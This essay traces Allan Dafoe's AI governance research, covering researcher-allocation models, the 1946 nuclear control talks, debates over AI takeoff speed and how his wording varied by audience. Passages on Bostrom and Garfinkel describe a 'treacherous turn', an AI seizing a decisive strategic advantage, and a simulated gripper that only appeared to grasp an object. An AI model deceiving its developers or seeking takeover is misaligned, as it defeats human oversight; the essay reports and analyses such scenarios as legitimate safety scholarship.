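V = 0.5√*s* + 0.3√*g* + 0.2√*e*, where *s* + *g* + *e* = 100.

The total is highest when one more researcher would add the same amount to each subject. This happens when the numbers of researchers are proportional to the squares of the weights, a ratio of 25:9:4.

| Researchers on superintelligence, general purpose technology and ecology | Value with diminishing returns | Value with constant returns |
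|---|---:|---:|
| 100, 0, 0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| One third each | 5.8 | 33 |
| 66, 24, 10 | 6.2 | 42 |

With diminishing returns the best mixture is worth about 23% more than concentration. With constant returns concentration wins easily.

Concentration can also be reasonable when returns diminish. If the weights are 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the best mixture is worth only about 0.4% more than putting everyone on superintelligence, and the effort of coordinating three programmes would probably cancel that gain. If no team achieves anything with fewer than 60 people, the community has enough people for only one. A computer scientist who can make steady progress on a well-defined safety problem may also reasonably give it a higher weight than a vaguer problem in international politics.

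People who worry about human extinction disagree about how much weight to give its possible causes. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought existential failure was more likely to come from other problems than from individual systems misaligned with their users or creators. He found "structural risk" a helpful way to frame such failures.

What a community should do next also depends on how its researchers are already distributed. Suppose the original weights hold, and 80 people already work on superintelligence and 10 on each of the other perspectives. One more researcher would add about 70% more value by studying general purpose technology than by studying superintelligence, even though superintelligence has the highest weight. A group in this position could broaden its research without changing its mind about takeoff. Dafoe's essay is therefore only weak evidence that he had come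 to doubt the superintelligence scenario, and he told his readers that work on it remained imperative.

### Research as preparation for later decisions

The second half of the essay is about how research on any of these subjects does good. In Dafoe's two-stage model, researchers first produce assets, and decision-makers later use them. The decision-makers might be heads of state, generals, company directors, activists or AI researchers. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared understanding of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections those advisers need.

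Dafoe uses the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable mainly because it answers particular questions. The model suits work on a COVID-19 vaccine, because everyone knows what the product should be and how people will use it. Dafoe thinks the model is popular partly because researchers have to persuade funders with a concrete story about their results, and because their careers depend on publications.

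Dafoe prefers a field-building model for AI governance. Someone who studies export controls, for example, may also learn how trade law works, meet officials, train a junior colleague and build a reputation for them both. He estimates that such by-products account for "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research. For AI safety, he attributes more of the value to the research itself, though still less than half.

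If the 80% estimate is right, a funder who considers only written findings counts a fifth of the value. This would be a reason to spend more on the field as a whole, but by itself it would change which projects to fund only if some build much more expertise or authority than others. If every project's by-products were worth four times its findings, the best project would be the same on either model.

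Dafoe still advises most people to concentrate on producing good research. He notes that governments award science grants mainly on the merits of the proposals, even though they justify the spending largely by wider benefits such as trained scientists and new businesses. He also expects the product model to become more suitable as problems become clearer and more urgent. For example, if countries were founding an important new institution, somebody would have to draft its constitution.

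One useful by-product Dafoe lists is giving "intellectual authority and prestige" to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. He was evidently open about wanting influence, at least with longtermist readers. But the essay recommends gaining authority only through good work on trade law or deterrence, not by avoiding an awkward word.

### The lesson of 1945–46

Dafoe's main example of preparation is the attempt to put nuclear technology under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his account of their dangers helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But Wells could not have foreseen the bargains, personalities and spying that shaped diplomacy after the Second World War. Dafoe concludes that a detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years in advance, is "almost guaranteed to fail", though he thinks people learn from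 trying to write one.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives a fuller history. In January 1946 the American secretary of state authorised a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to prepare a proposal. The committee finished its report in March. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union more than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, made important changes before presenting it to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union answered with a rival plan a few days later, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

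The speed of the committee's work supports Dafoe's view. Its members could produce a detailed plan in about two months because Oppenheimer and his colleagues already understood the technology. Individuals also affected what happened to the plan afterward. In Dafoe's account, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost stopped it, and Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe infers that experts need both knowledge and trusted access to the people in power.

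But the experts had a good deal of access in 1946, and the negotiations still failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make them fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The case is therefore better evidence that experts can shape a proposal than that they can secure an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from nuclear technology. For example, governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI, and a nuclear test is easier to detect than dangerous software.

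### Objections

One reader commenting on the essay asked why it helped to treat AI governance as a single field that includes both people managing a crash programme for superintelligence and people protecting equality from the effects of ordinary AI. GovAI's Markus Anderljung, in *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, answered that the two problems call for overlapping knowledge, such as how governments developed and deployed earlier powerful technologies. He added that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing, so it was too early to specialise. The reader replied that the history of nuclear weapons is of little use for understanding inequality. Anderljung partly agreed and expected sub-fields to form in time.

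They came closest to agreeing on a negative definition, that AI governance covers everything non-technical that people need to sort out about AI risk. This is a convenient label for a young field, but it doesn't show that a discovery in one part of the field will help with another. Some subjects are more clearly connected than others. Dafoe points out, for example, that competition policy for technology companies affects rivalry between great powers, and vice versa. Three years later, *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) reviewed the literature and still treated it as one field, but made policy proposals a separate strand of work.

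A simpler objection to the 80% estimate is that Dafoe gives no data for it. He presents it as his own belief, and his argument needs only most of the value to lie outside the findings. Even that would be difficult to establish, because it would require comparing a report's usefulness with that of its author's later advice. Dafoe did have relevant experience, and writes that he had learned a great deal about international control that he could not easily put on paper but could apply to a particular situation. But his sense of having learned a lot does not show how much that knowledge affected anyone's decisions.

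The theory as a whole is also hard to test. If governments handle AI well in 2040, many people will claim some credit, and if they handle it badly, supporters can say the field was too small. Almost any competent research adds to somebody's knowledge or reputation, so the theory could justify GovAI's paper on women's suffrage as easily as its work on export controls. Dafoe also published the essay after most of the group's work from this period had come out, so he may have been explaining choices its members had made for other reasons. Even supporters of the field found it hard to design research that would show which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, as Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*.

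A partial test of Dafoe's theory is whether the field produced advisers with access to important decisions. Dafoe himself became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His theory would lead us to expect an experienced researcher to reach that kind of position, but this is only one appointment, and it doesn't show that the company made better decisions because of him.

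### The handbook chapter

Dafoe wrote the opening chapter of *The Oxford handbook of AI governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024), which has 49 chapters on subjects from smart cities to NATO. He again argues that the field should be as broad as the changes it studies, but does not repeat the estimate of 80%. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning work on pressing problems that will also be relevant to extreme ones later. He says the concept of transformative AI broadens the focus beyond misaligned superintelligence, and quotes both Karnofsky's definition and his own.

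Dafoe has also changed his three perspectives, and now treats AI as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. Each is roughly a special case of the one before. Viewing AI as an information technology draws attention to monopoly, surveillance and the speed of events. For instance, digital services cost a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, so a few firms tend to dominate. Intelligence technologies include anything that helps people solve mental tasks, from an abacus to a bureaucracy or a market. Dafoe calls this last perspective the least developed, but he thinks it arguably reveals the most important effects of AI.

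Dafoe also illustrates structural risk with a mathematical model, the war of attrition, in which two players keep raising their bids until one gives up, and both bear the cost. In a standard version, each player privately values the prize at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The average value is ½ and each player's average cost is ⅙, so rational players spend a third of the prize's average value. Dafoe applies this to leaders who believe that winning a race for AI would be as good as a nuclear war would be bad, and concludes that they might accept up to a 33% risk of nuclear war.

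That figure is only a rough guide, because the third is an average rather than a limit. A nuclear war would also harm both sides at once, while players in the model suffer separate losses. Dafoe adds that real leaders may be overconfident, may not understand the contest and may care about honour, all of which could make the race more dangerous than the model predicts. But the argument requires only that leaders believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage, even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

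Dafoe still includes superintelligence among the chapter's risks, but describes it in less startling terms. He acknowledges that out-of-control AI "can seem implausible to some", so he suggests starting with a familiar political problem, the control of armies, companies and parties. Generals sometimes stage coups, and executives sometimes defraud their shareholders. He argues that controlling a powerful AI system is a similar problem, made harder because the system may be far more intelligent than the people in charge of it.

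## Whether beliefs about AI takeoff changed

In his 2018 research agenda, two years before his essay on impact, Dafoe tied the choice of research subjects to beliefs about takeoff. He opened the first research chapter by asking how rapid and general AI progress would be, because much of the work he proposed depended on the answer. In a sudden, broad advance, most transformative capabilities would "come online at the same explosive moment".

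If AI surveillance arrives ten years before AI that can do scientific research, scholars can usefully ask how governments will use the surveillance in the meantime. If both arrive in the same month, there is no such period to study. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff would still have reason to work on racing, safety and control of the winning project, so only part of the agenda depended on gradual progress.

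### How progress could be sudden

Dafoe listed several ways in which rapid, general progress might come about, and admitted that they overlap:

- Many tasks may depend on one ability. Deep learning, for example, improved image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing.
- A missing input may arrive and make others useful, as better engines did for powered flight.
- Advances in different areas may feed one another. Better language understanding would make it cheaper to build datasets from the internet, and those datasets could in turn improve language understanding.
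- AI may speed up AI research, so that each generation of systems brings the next one sooner.
- Investment in AI research may rise steeply.
- Training a system may take far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one copy could at once run thousands.

He illustrated the point about missing inputs with a formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs:

P = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*)

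Dafoe leaves *X*, *Y* and *Z* unnamed, but they can stand for algorithms, computing power and data. If *X* = 0 while *Y* and *Z* are both 1, then P = 0. Raising *X* alone to 1 lifts P to 1, which Dafoe calls an unjammed bottleneck. If *X* and *Y* are both 0 and *Z* is 1, the data are an "overhang", a reserve that has no effect until the other two inputs also reach 1.

An overhang determines how far a sudden advance can go, but it doesn't make the advance sudden. If algorithms are at 1 and the other inputs are at 10, P is 1. A breakthrough that takes algorithms straight to 10 multiplies progress by ten, and further improvement in algorithms adds nothing until computing power and data grow too. But if algorithms climb from 1 to 10 in small steps over a decade, progress climbs in the same small steps, however much computing power is unused.

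AI that speeds up AI research might cause an intelligence explosion. Dafoe's condition for one is an "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1", meaning each generation's improvement is larger than the one before. If every improvement is 1.2 times the last, ten generations add up to about 26 times the first improvement, and the total keeps growing ever faster. If every improvement is 0.8 times the last, the AI still keeps improving, but the total never exceeds five times the first improvement.

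Dafoe did not say which case he expected. He named Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among those who had argued for rapid general progress. He named the economist Robin Hanson and the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace among the sceptics. He noted that technology usually advances gradually and unevenly, which favours the sceptics. In a footnote, he found it plausible that artificial general intelligence would set off rapid progress everywhere, though such a system might be much harder to build than superhuman tools for surveillance or hacking.

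### Bostrom's argument and the role of a jump

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had given his own formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimisation power (well-directed effort) that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). People supply nearly all the effort at first. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so effort grows along with intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is only linear.

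Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking should either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate enormously. Anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who worked at GovAI, examined how much of Bostrom's case depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Adamczewski described this jump as one of the book's three main features, along with a focus on alignment (making an AI system's goals match human values) and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski explained that the jump supports that conclusion in three ways. It lets one system gain a decisive strategic advantage, since no rival is close behind. It prevents people from solving alignment by trial and error on weaker systems. It also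 makes a "treacherous turn" more likely, in which a machine behaves well while weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. With gradual progress, people would probably catch less capable machines trying the same deception and failing.

### Christiano and AI Impacts

The best-known case for gradual progress was *Takeoff speeds* by Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher then working at OpenAI. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, against a usual rate of about 3%, and doubling in one year takes 100%. His slow takeoff would therefore involve much faster growth than the world economy has ever known.

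Christiano reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of human-level AI would have almost as great an impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the most powerful ones exist. He thought this argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The best objection to gradual takeoff that Christiano knew of was based on evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans do science. If AI slightly below the human level were no more useful to scientists than a chimpanzee, useful AI would seem to appear suddenly. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make even their weaker systems useful.

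Grace (2018) published her own assessment, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, on the same day, 24 February 2018. She led the research project AI Impacts and had worked with Dafoe on the survey of when AI would exceed human performance. She was disappointed by how rarely the debate had changed anyone's mind. Much of the evidence existed only in private conversations, so she began to collect it in writing. She thought a small group or an AI was less likely to take over the world without a sudden jump, but still could.

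AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a collection of arguments and replies, measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007.

| Argument for a jump | Reply |
|---|---|
| Humans achieved far more than other apes after a short period of evolution. | Evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, and language and shared knowledge may explain more than individual intelligence does. |
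| AI will improve itself in a feedback loop. | Feedback loops are common, but very few become fast enough to dominate the world. |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. | People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. |
| A developer could quickly make many copies of the first human-level system. | The copies would replace slightly worse programs that were already widespread. |
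| A system that can replace a person must be much better than people at parts of the job. | New technology can usually assist people before it replaces them. |

AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing and still called the question open. It kept that position when it updated the page in May 2020.

By then Grace's team had also looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, and reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020). Ten events had clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, the most dramatic being the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

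The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a more instructive case. Aeroplanes had gradually become faster than ships, but they couldn't set a record for the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the crossing speed roughly quadrupled, so steady improvement in range had produced a jump in crossing speed. AI could have similar thresholds, for example if companies can leave a system unsupervised only once it is reliable enough. Since Grace's team went looking for jumps, its figures probably overstate how common they are, but they also show that someone can believe progress is generally gradual and still accept exceptions.

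### What the Oxford researchers reported

In his post, written in February 2019 and published in May, Adamczewski observed that some newer arguments for worrying about AI no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Christiano and Grace still saw alignment as the problem, but feared that human values would gradually lose influence as misaligned systems spread through the economy. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes values.

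Dafoe's agenda lists war and value erosion among the catastrophic risks, and the group's first major report was about misuse. The shift that Adamczewski described therefore included his own colleagues' work, but it was a shift in published arguments. He complained that it was not always clear which arguments actually motivated people, and he urged them to explain. If someone inside GovAI could not tell in early 2019, the published papers are an uncertain guide to what their authors believed.

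Adamczewski credited many of his ideas to Ben Garfinkel, so their accounts are not independent. The year before, at EA Global in London, Garfinkel had argued in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that the published arguments for existential accidents were not decisive. He thought it unclear whether to expect massive jumps in the ability of a single system, and referred the audience to Grace and Christiano. He also noted that most of the writing on the subject predated the recent rise of deep learning.

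Garfinkel warned in his talk that a technology can change the world enormously without giving anyone a good opportunity to steer it. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to turn out well for people in the twenty-first century would have had little idea what to do. So AI could be transformative without being a good subject for longtermists to work on. Garfinkel still favoured work on AI safety and governance, partly because he thought fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing it with long-term effects in mind.

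He also warned about "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, its members should suspect themselves of motivated reasoning. Researchers who changed their beliefs may have honestly abandoned a weak argument and found better ones, or they may have looked for new arguments because they already wanted to work on AI.

Garfinkel gave rough probabilities in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded about a year before publishing it in July 2020. He also objected to what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a machine with roughly the abilities of a human mind. He found no direct argument in *Superintelligence* for expecting this rather than a smoother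 path, in which AI masters more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. On the smoother path, the first machine able to do everything a person can do would already be far better than people at most tasks.

Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that technological and economic change would eventually become radically faster, as it has over the past few centuries. If it did, he put the chance that the transition would take about two years or less below 5%.

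A smoother path would give people more time to prepare, and more small failures to learn from. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be handling the object. If deceptive systems first appear in such harmless forms, developers will have many chances to notice them.

Lempel and colleagues also record Garfinkel's account of why others expected a discontinuity. Some researchers expected a single great insight, while others thought that computers would soon match the brain's computing power and that human-level AI would follow. Garfinkel pointed out that AI had so far to go that anyone who expected it to replace human labour within ten years must also expect some discontinuity. He had not seen a detailed written case for one, so he relied on the usual pattern of technological progress. One objection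 he had received was that he might be giving some arguments too little weight merely because nobody had written them up properly.

### Changed minds or new people

The most direct testimony about other people's views comes from an online question session held shortly after the interview came out. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that over the previous two or three years many people in the effective altruism community, himself included, had become more sceptical of the classic arguments. He was confident that people, on average, now thought a discontinuity less likely. By his account, they also worried about a wider range of problems and increasingly favoured a broad portfolio of longtermist work, which is close to what Dafoe recommended two months later.

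Garfinkel could not fully explain the change. Christiano's post seemed to have been influential, but Garfinkel saw no reason why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s. Machine learning had largely displaced older approaches to AI before *Superintelligence* came out, so that was not new evidence either. He suspected that people had deferred too much to one another, and acknowledged that he might remember the older view as more widely shared than it was.

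One participant remembered events differently, recalling that in the summer of 2017 people at key organisations were already describing the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk" as something the field had replaced. At an event on AI strategy that winter, few people seemed to expect a rapid takeoff. The participant thought most people with considered views had kept them, and that the overall distribution of views had changed because younger researchers joined the field. The participant also said Dafoe had raised new concerns, whereas Christiano might only have been explaining in public what he had long believed.

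The participant at first attributed the newcomers' views to their training in machine learning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that he and others had come from different branches of computer science and had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI. Shah's memories were closer to Garfinkel's. The participant corrected the comment but still saw little evidence that individuals had changed their minds. The participant also noted an "arguably extreme spread of views" within FHI alone, so it is doubtful that the institute ever had a single belief about takeoff that could change.

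A reader of Adamczewski's post had proposed something similar. The reader wrote that somebody in 2010 surely thought the main danger of AI was its use by bad people, and that the difference might be that people with this view were now "inside the fence". This fits GovAI well, since some of its new subjects came with new staff. But Garfinkel reported that his own views had changed, so newcomers cannot be the whole explanation.

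Some people did learn from the debate. One reader of *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* reported moving strongly towards continuous takeoff, though "from a position of ignorance", so this reader was forming a view rather than giving up a belief in sudden takeoff.

### How much a change of belief would alter

Even people who changed their minds may have changed them only a little. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay based on conversations and online comments, people had become less confident in a sudden jump but kept much of the older view. Bostrom's graph of takeoff shows the rate of progress rising abruptly when AI reaches the human level, and again at the crossover. The essay adds a curve that steepens steadily from the present, because AI that helps researchers a little should come before AI that helps them a lot. The two curves are about equally steep once AI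 is superhuman. The steady curve reaches the human level sooner if the research is equally hard in both cases.

In an interview that the essay quotes, Christiano says safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would be very rapid once human-level AI existed. They disagreed mainly about the years before that. A researcher could accept everything in *Takeoff speeds* and still expect superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI.

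Slow takeoff need not remove the danger of one actor taking over the world, either. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that Christiano was right and that the future would resemble the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. His argument runs as follows:

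1. At several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If change is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. A leading project could build such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own secret.

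The third step avoids the usual objection that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and its nearest rival makes 10. Both keep their discoveries secret, while everyone else combined publishes 200 a year. After three years the leader can use 636 discoveries, only 36 of which it made itself, and its rival can use 630.

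The value of that lead depends on whether one discovery can substitute for another. The rival catches up in about ten days if any six discoveries will do, but needs about seven months if it has to rediscover six of the leader's own secrets at its usual pace. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore depends on secrets being hard to replace and hard to steal. He noted that the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb even though its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. He offered the argument as an analogy and wasn't very confident in it.

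Even a large fall in confidence may do little to change the priorities of people who worry about extreme risks. Another reader of Adamczewski's post had the impression that many who worried about a discontinuity had always thought it less than 50% likely, and prepared for it because so much was at stake. If their estimate drops from 30% to 10%, superintelligence may still be the most important thing to work on. Dafoe's conference slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, list as the first "common misunderstanding" the idea that paying attention to a risk means thinking it probable. By the same logic, Dafoe's increased attention to other risks does not mean that he had come to think superintelligence improbable.

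### Which came first

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016, and Dafoe and Flynn were both using the term in 2017, before Christiano and Grace published their arguments, so those posts cannot be the source of the term. They could still have influenced Dafoe's August 2018 agenda, which cites both.

The doubts were older than the posts, however. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky about takeoff in 2008. If people at key organisations already regarded the old model as outdated by the summer of 2017, doubts were spreading at about the time Dafoe used the new term in Boston. Garfinkel's period of two or three years before July 2020 also begins around then. The doubts may therefore have encouraged the new vocabulary, but both recollections date from 2020 and are too imprecise to establish which came first.

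Dafoe's own texts show little change. The summary of the Boston talk, Dafoe (2017), predicts "superhuman AI in strategically relevant domains" within several decades. The abstract of the 2018 agenda attributes almost the same forecast to experts. Both refer to particular domains and leave open whether AI will master everything at once. If Dafoe ever firmly believed in a sudden, general takeoff, he had probably stopped writing as if he did before 2018.

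A change in beliefs about takeoff would explain the growing range of subjects better than it would explain the switch to the term "transformative AI". Garfinkel linked lower confidence in a discontinuity with broader portfolios, and Dafoe explained why gradual progress would make more subjects worth studying. But it is uncertain whether the change of belief came before the broader range of subjects, since the group held its workshop on malicious uses of AI in 2017.

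### The takeoff question in late 2026

Researchers can now observe AI contributing to AI research, but they still disagree about how much it speeds progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (*Decrypt*, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (*The News International*, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

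The two statements are compatible if improvements are also becoming harder to find. In terms of Bostrom's formula, AI would be adding optimisation power while recalcitrance rose to match it, and progress would stay steady only because of AI's help. The acceleration may also be too recent to appear in the October figures.

Other evidence is mixed. AI has proved famous theorems before it could do most ordinary jobs, which fits the uneven progress that Dafoe and Garfinkel thought likely. But developers achieved much of this with general-purpose models, as in the first mechanism on Dafoe's list and contrary to Drexler's expectation of separate services. World output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, let alone within one year, so Christiano's prediction remains open. It could fail even without a jump in AI's abilities if superhuman systems arrive before businesses have had time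 to adopt weaker ones.

Authors in Oxford have returned to the intelligence explosion since 2025, mainly at Forethought, a research organisation in the city. The clearest example is William MacAskill, who had observed in a podcast interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". He and Fin Moorhouse later argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that once AI had fully automated AI research, better software would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but they put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about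 20%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare for new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, the treatment of digital minds and other problems that would arrive in quick succession. They don't conclude that everyone should study how to control a single superintelligence. Their list of problems is about as broad as Dafoe's, although they expect much faster change than most sceptics of 2020 did. So a researcher can have a broad agenda without expecting a slow takeoff, which makes it harder to infer from the Oxford group's broader research that its members had changed their minds about takeoff.

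The events of 2026 also cannot settle what those researchers believed between 2018 and 2020. A sudden jump next year would not prove that Garfinkel was wrong to give it less than a 10% chance, since unlikely events sometimes happen. It would matter more for judging whether the field was right to spread its effort so widely. Garfinkel said in 2020 that the community's newer, more relaxed views might be the mistaken ones.

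## Whether the wording was chosen for policymakers and academics

If Dafoe chose his words for credibility, they should have varied with his audience more than with the year. He explained his work to many kinds of people between 2017 and early 2021, often with the same examples, so one can compare the words he used with each.

This explanation would be less likely if his wording was as mild with effective altruists and AI safety specialists as it was with academics, officials and the public.

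### What each audience heard

The comparison includes Dafoe's talk, interview and essay for effective altruists, as well as his slides for machine-learning researchers at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in 2017 and for AI safety specialists in January 2019. In August 2018 he discussed AI policy on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. That year he also gave an interview to the *Journal of International Affairs*, whose readers include scholars and policy professionals. Big Think's *How will we govern super-powerful AI?* (2021), a short video for the general public, had the broadest audience.

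| Audience | Date | Main terms | Superintelligence? | Extinction or existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists (Boston talk) | 2017 | Transformative AI, superintelligence, human-level machine intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-learning researchers (NIPS slides) | 2017 | Advanced AI | No, though AGI appears | Only on a chart among the spare slides |
| Effective altruists (80,000 Hours interview) | May 2018 | Transformative AI | Yes | Yes |
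| People interested in AI policy (podcast) | August 2018 | Transformative AI, general purpose technology | Only as the title of Bostrom's book | Not in his account of the group's work |
| Scholars and policy professionals (journal interview) | 2018 | Advanced AI | Not in his opening answer | Not in his opening answer |
| AI safety specialists (slides) | January 2019 | Transformative AI, general purpose technology | Only in a quotation | No |
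| Longtermists (EA Forum essay) | September 2020 | Superintelligence, as one of three perspectives | Yes | Yes |
| General public (Big Think video) | January 2021 | Transformative general purpose technology | No | Only from the narrator |

Dafoe's openness about catastrophe varied with the audience. He named both superintelligence and a threat to humanity's existence every time he addressed effective altruists. In Boston, he reported from his survey that the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machines would turn out extremely badly or lead to human extinction, and he remarked on how unusual it was for people to say this about their own industry. At NIPS, he spoke to members of the profession he had surveyed. He showed them when their colleagues expected human-level machines to arrive, but he put the chart of good and bad outcomes among the spare slides after the end of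 the talk.

The term "transformative AI" doesn't follow this pattern. Dafoe used it freely with effective altruists, and three of his slides for the safety specialists have the abbreviation "TAI" as their heading. He used "advanced AI" for the journal's readers and "general purpose technology" for the public. At NIPS he spoke of "narrow transformative capabilities" in fields such as finance, surveillance and cyber-operations. He did sometimes use the full term with academics. In an undated notice for a talk at Stanford University's security centre, he described his new research as being on the international politics of transformative AI. But if he had a special vocabulary for outsiders, it was mainly "advanced AI" and "general purpose technology". A wish for credibility may explain which terms he avoided with outsiders, but it doesn't explain well why he adopted "transformative AI".

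The slides for safety specialists also fit poorly with the credibility explanation. These listeners needed the least persuading, yet Dafoe's slides mention superintelligence only in a quoted principle that it should benefit all of humanity. Perhaps he saw no need to tell people who work on AI safety that AI might be catastrophic. The omission would then not be evidence of why he chose his wording, but omissions elsewhere may have equally innocent causes. Slides contain less than a speaker says, an interviewer chooses the questions, and a video producer cuts most of what a guest says.

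The way Dafoe organised his subject is better evidence of tailoring. His 2020 essay for longtermists gave three perspectives on AI, one of which was superintelligence. His later handbook chapter for academics used three other headings, all of them kinds of technology. He had already used those headings on the podcast in August 2018, so they don't show a change of mind after 2020. He had both schemes available, and used the one that included superintelligence for the readers most worried about it.

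Dafoe still told outsiders that the stakes were high. In the journal interview he called the building and use of advanced AI the defining development of the century, and in the Big Think video he said that governing AI was the most important issue facing the world. But his account of how things might go wrong changed. He told both the Boston audience and Big Think's viewers that the problem was not a machine that wakes up and wants to rule. In Boston he explained, following Stuart Russell, that a machine could be dangerous because it pursues a badly specified goal too effectively. On Big Think he said instead that the issue was whether AI would be powerful and generate wealth, and his examples of harm were loneliness, traffic congestion and accidental military escalation. The narrator, not Dafoe, brought up the survival of the species. Someone who saw only the video would not learn that Dafoe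 took the loss of control over AI seriously.

### Reasons the researchers gave

The Oxford researchers gave three kinds of reasons for choosing a milder word: to help people believe them, to help people understand them, and to avoid the harm that the stronger word might itself do.

People in this field worried about their credibility. After Dafoe's Boston talk, his host recalled that seven to ten years earlier "only weirdos" had been willing to discuss the subject, and was glad that respectable academics had joined in. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that a doctoral student and supervisor were surprised to meet at the first big AI safety conference, in Puerto Rico, because neither had known the other was interested. He described such an interest as almost taboo at the time.

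The plainest statement about credibility is in Miles Brundage's 2017 career guide for 80,000 Hours, though the guide is more about choosing work than choosing words. Brundage thought research on short-term policy, such as rules for driverless cars, was less likely to have a large impact. But he called it a necessary or useful step for many people who needed "the skills and credibility necessary to work on more pressing questions" about much more advanced AI. Wiblin introduced the guide by asking who would decide when a "smarter-than-human AI system" was safe to deploy, so the intended readers knew the credibility was for work on such systems.

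Dafoe gave similar advice to students. He told Wiblin that few professors were studying transformative AI but many were sympathetic, "especially if you can get the framing right" by fitting the project to an existing scholarly vocabulary. A political scientist could frame it as a study of dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), of past international cooperation, or of how governments compete for leadership in an industry. He said economists were already treating transformative AI as a legitimate topic, so the term evidently had some academic standing by the time of the interview.

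But he did not want students to choose their topics by how respectable they were. He complained that political scientists preferred quantitative methods and experiments, which are hard to apply to the future, and he wanted the choice of method to depend on the question. He advised students to keep their subject but describe it in terms familiar to their department. This would help them be believed, and also understood, because a supervisor can judge a thesis on dual-use technology much better than one on superintelligence.

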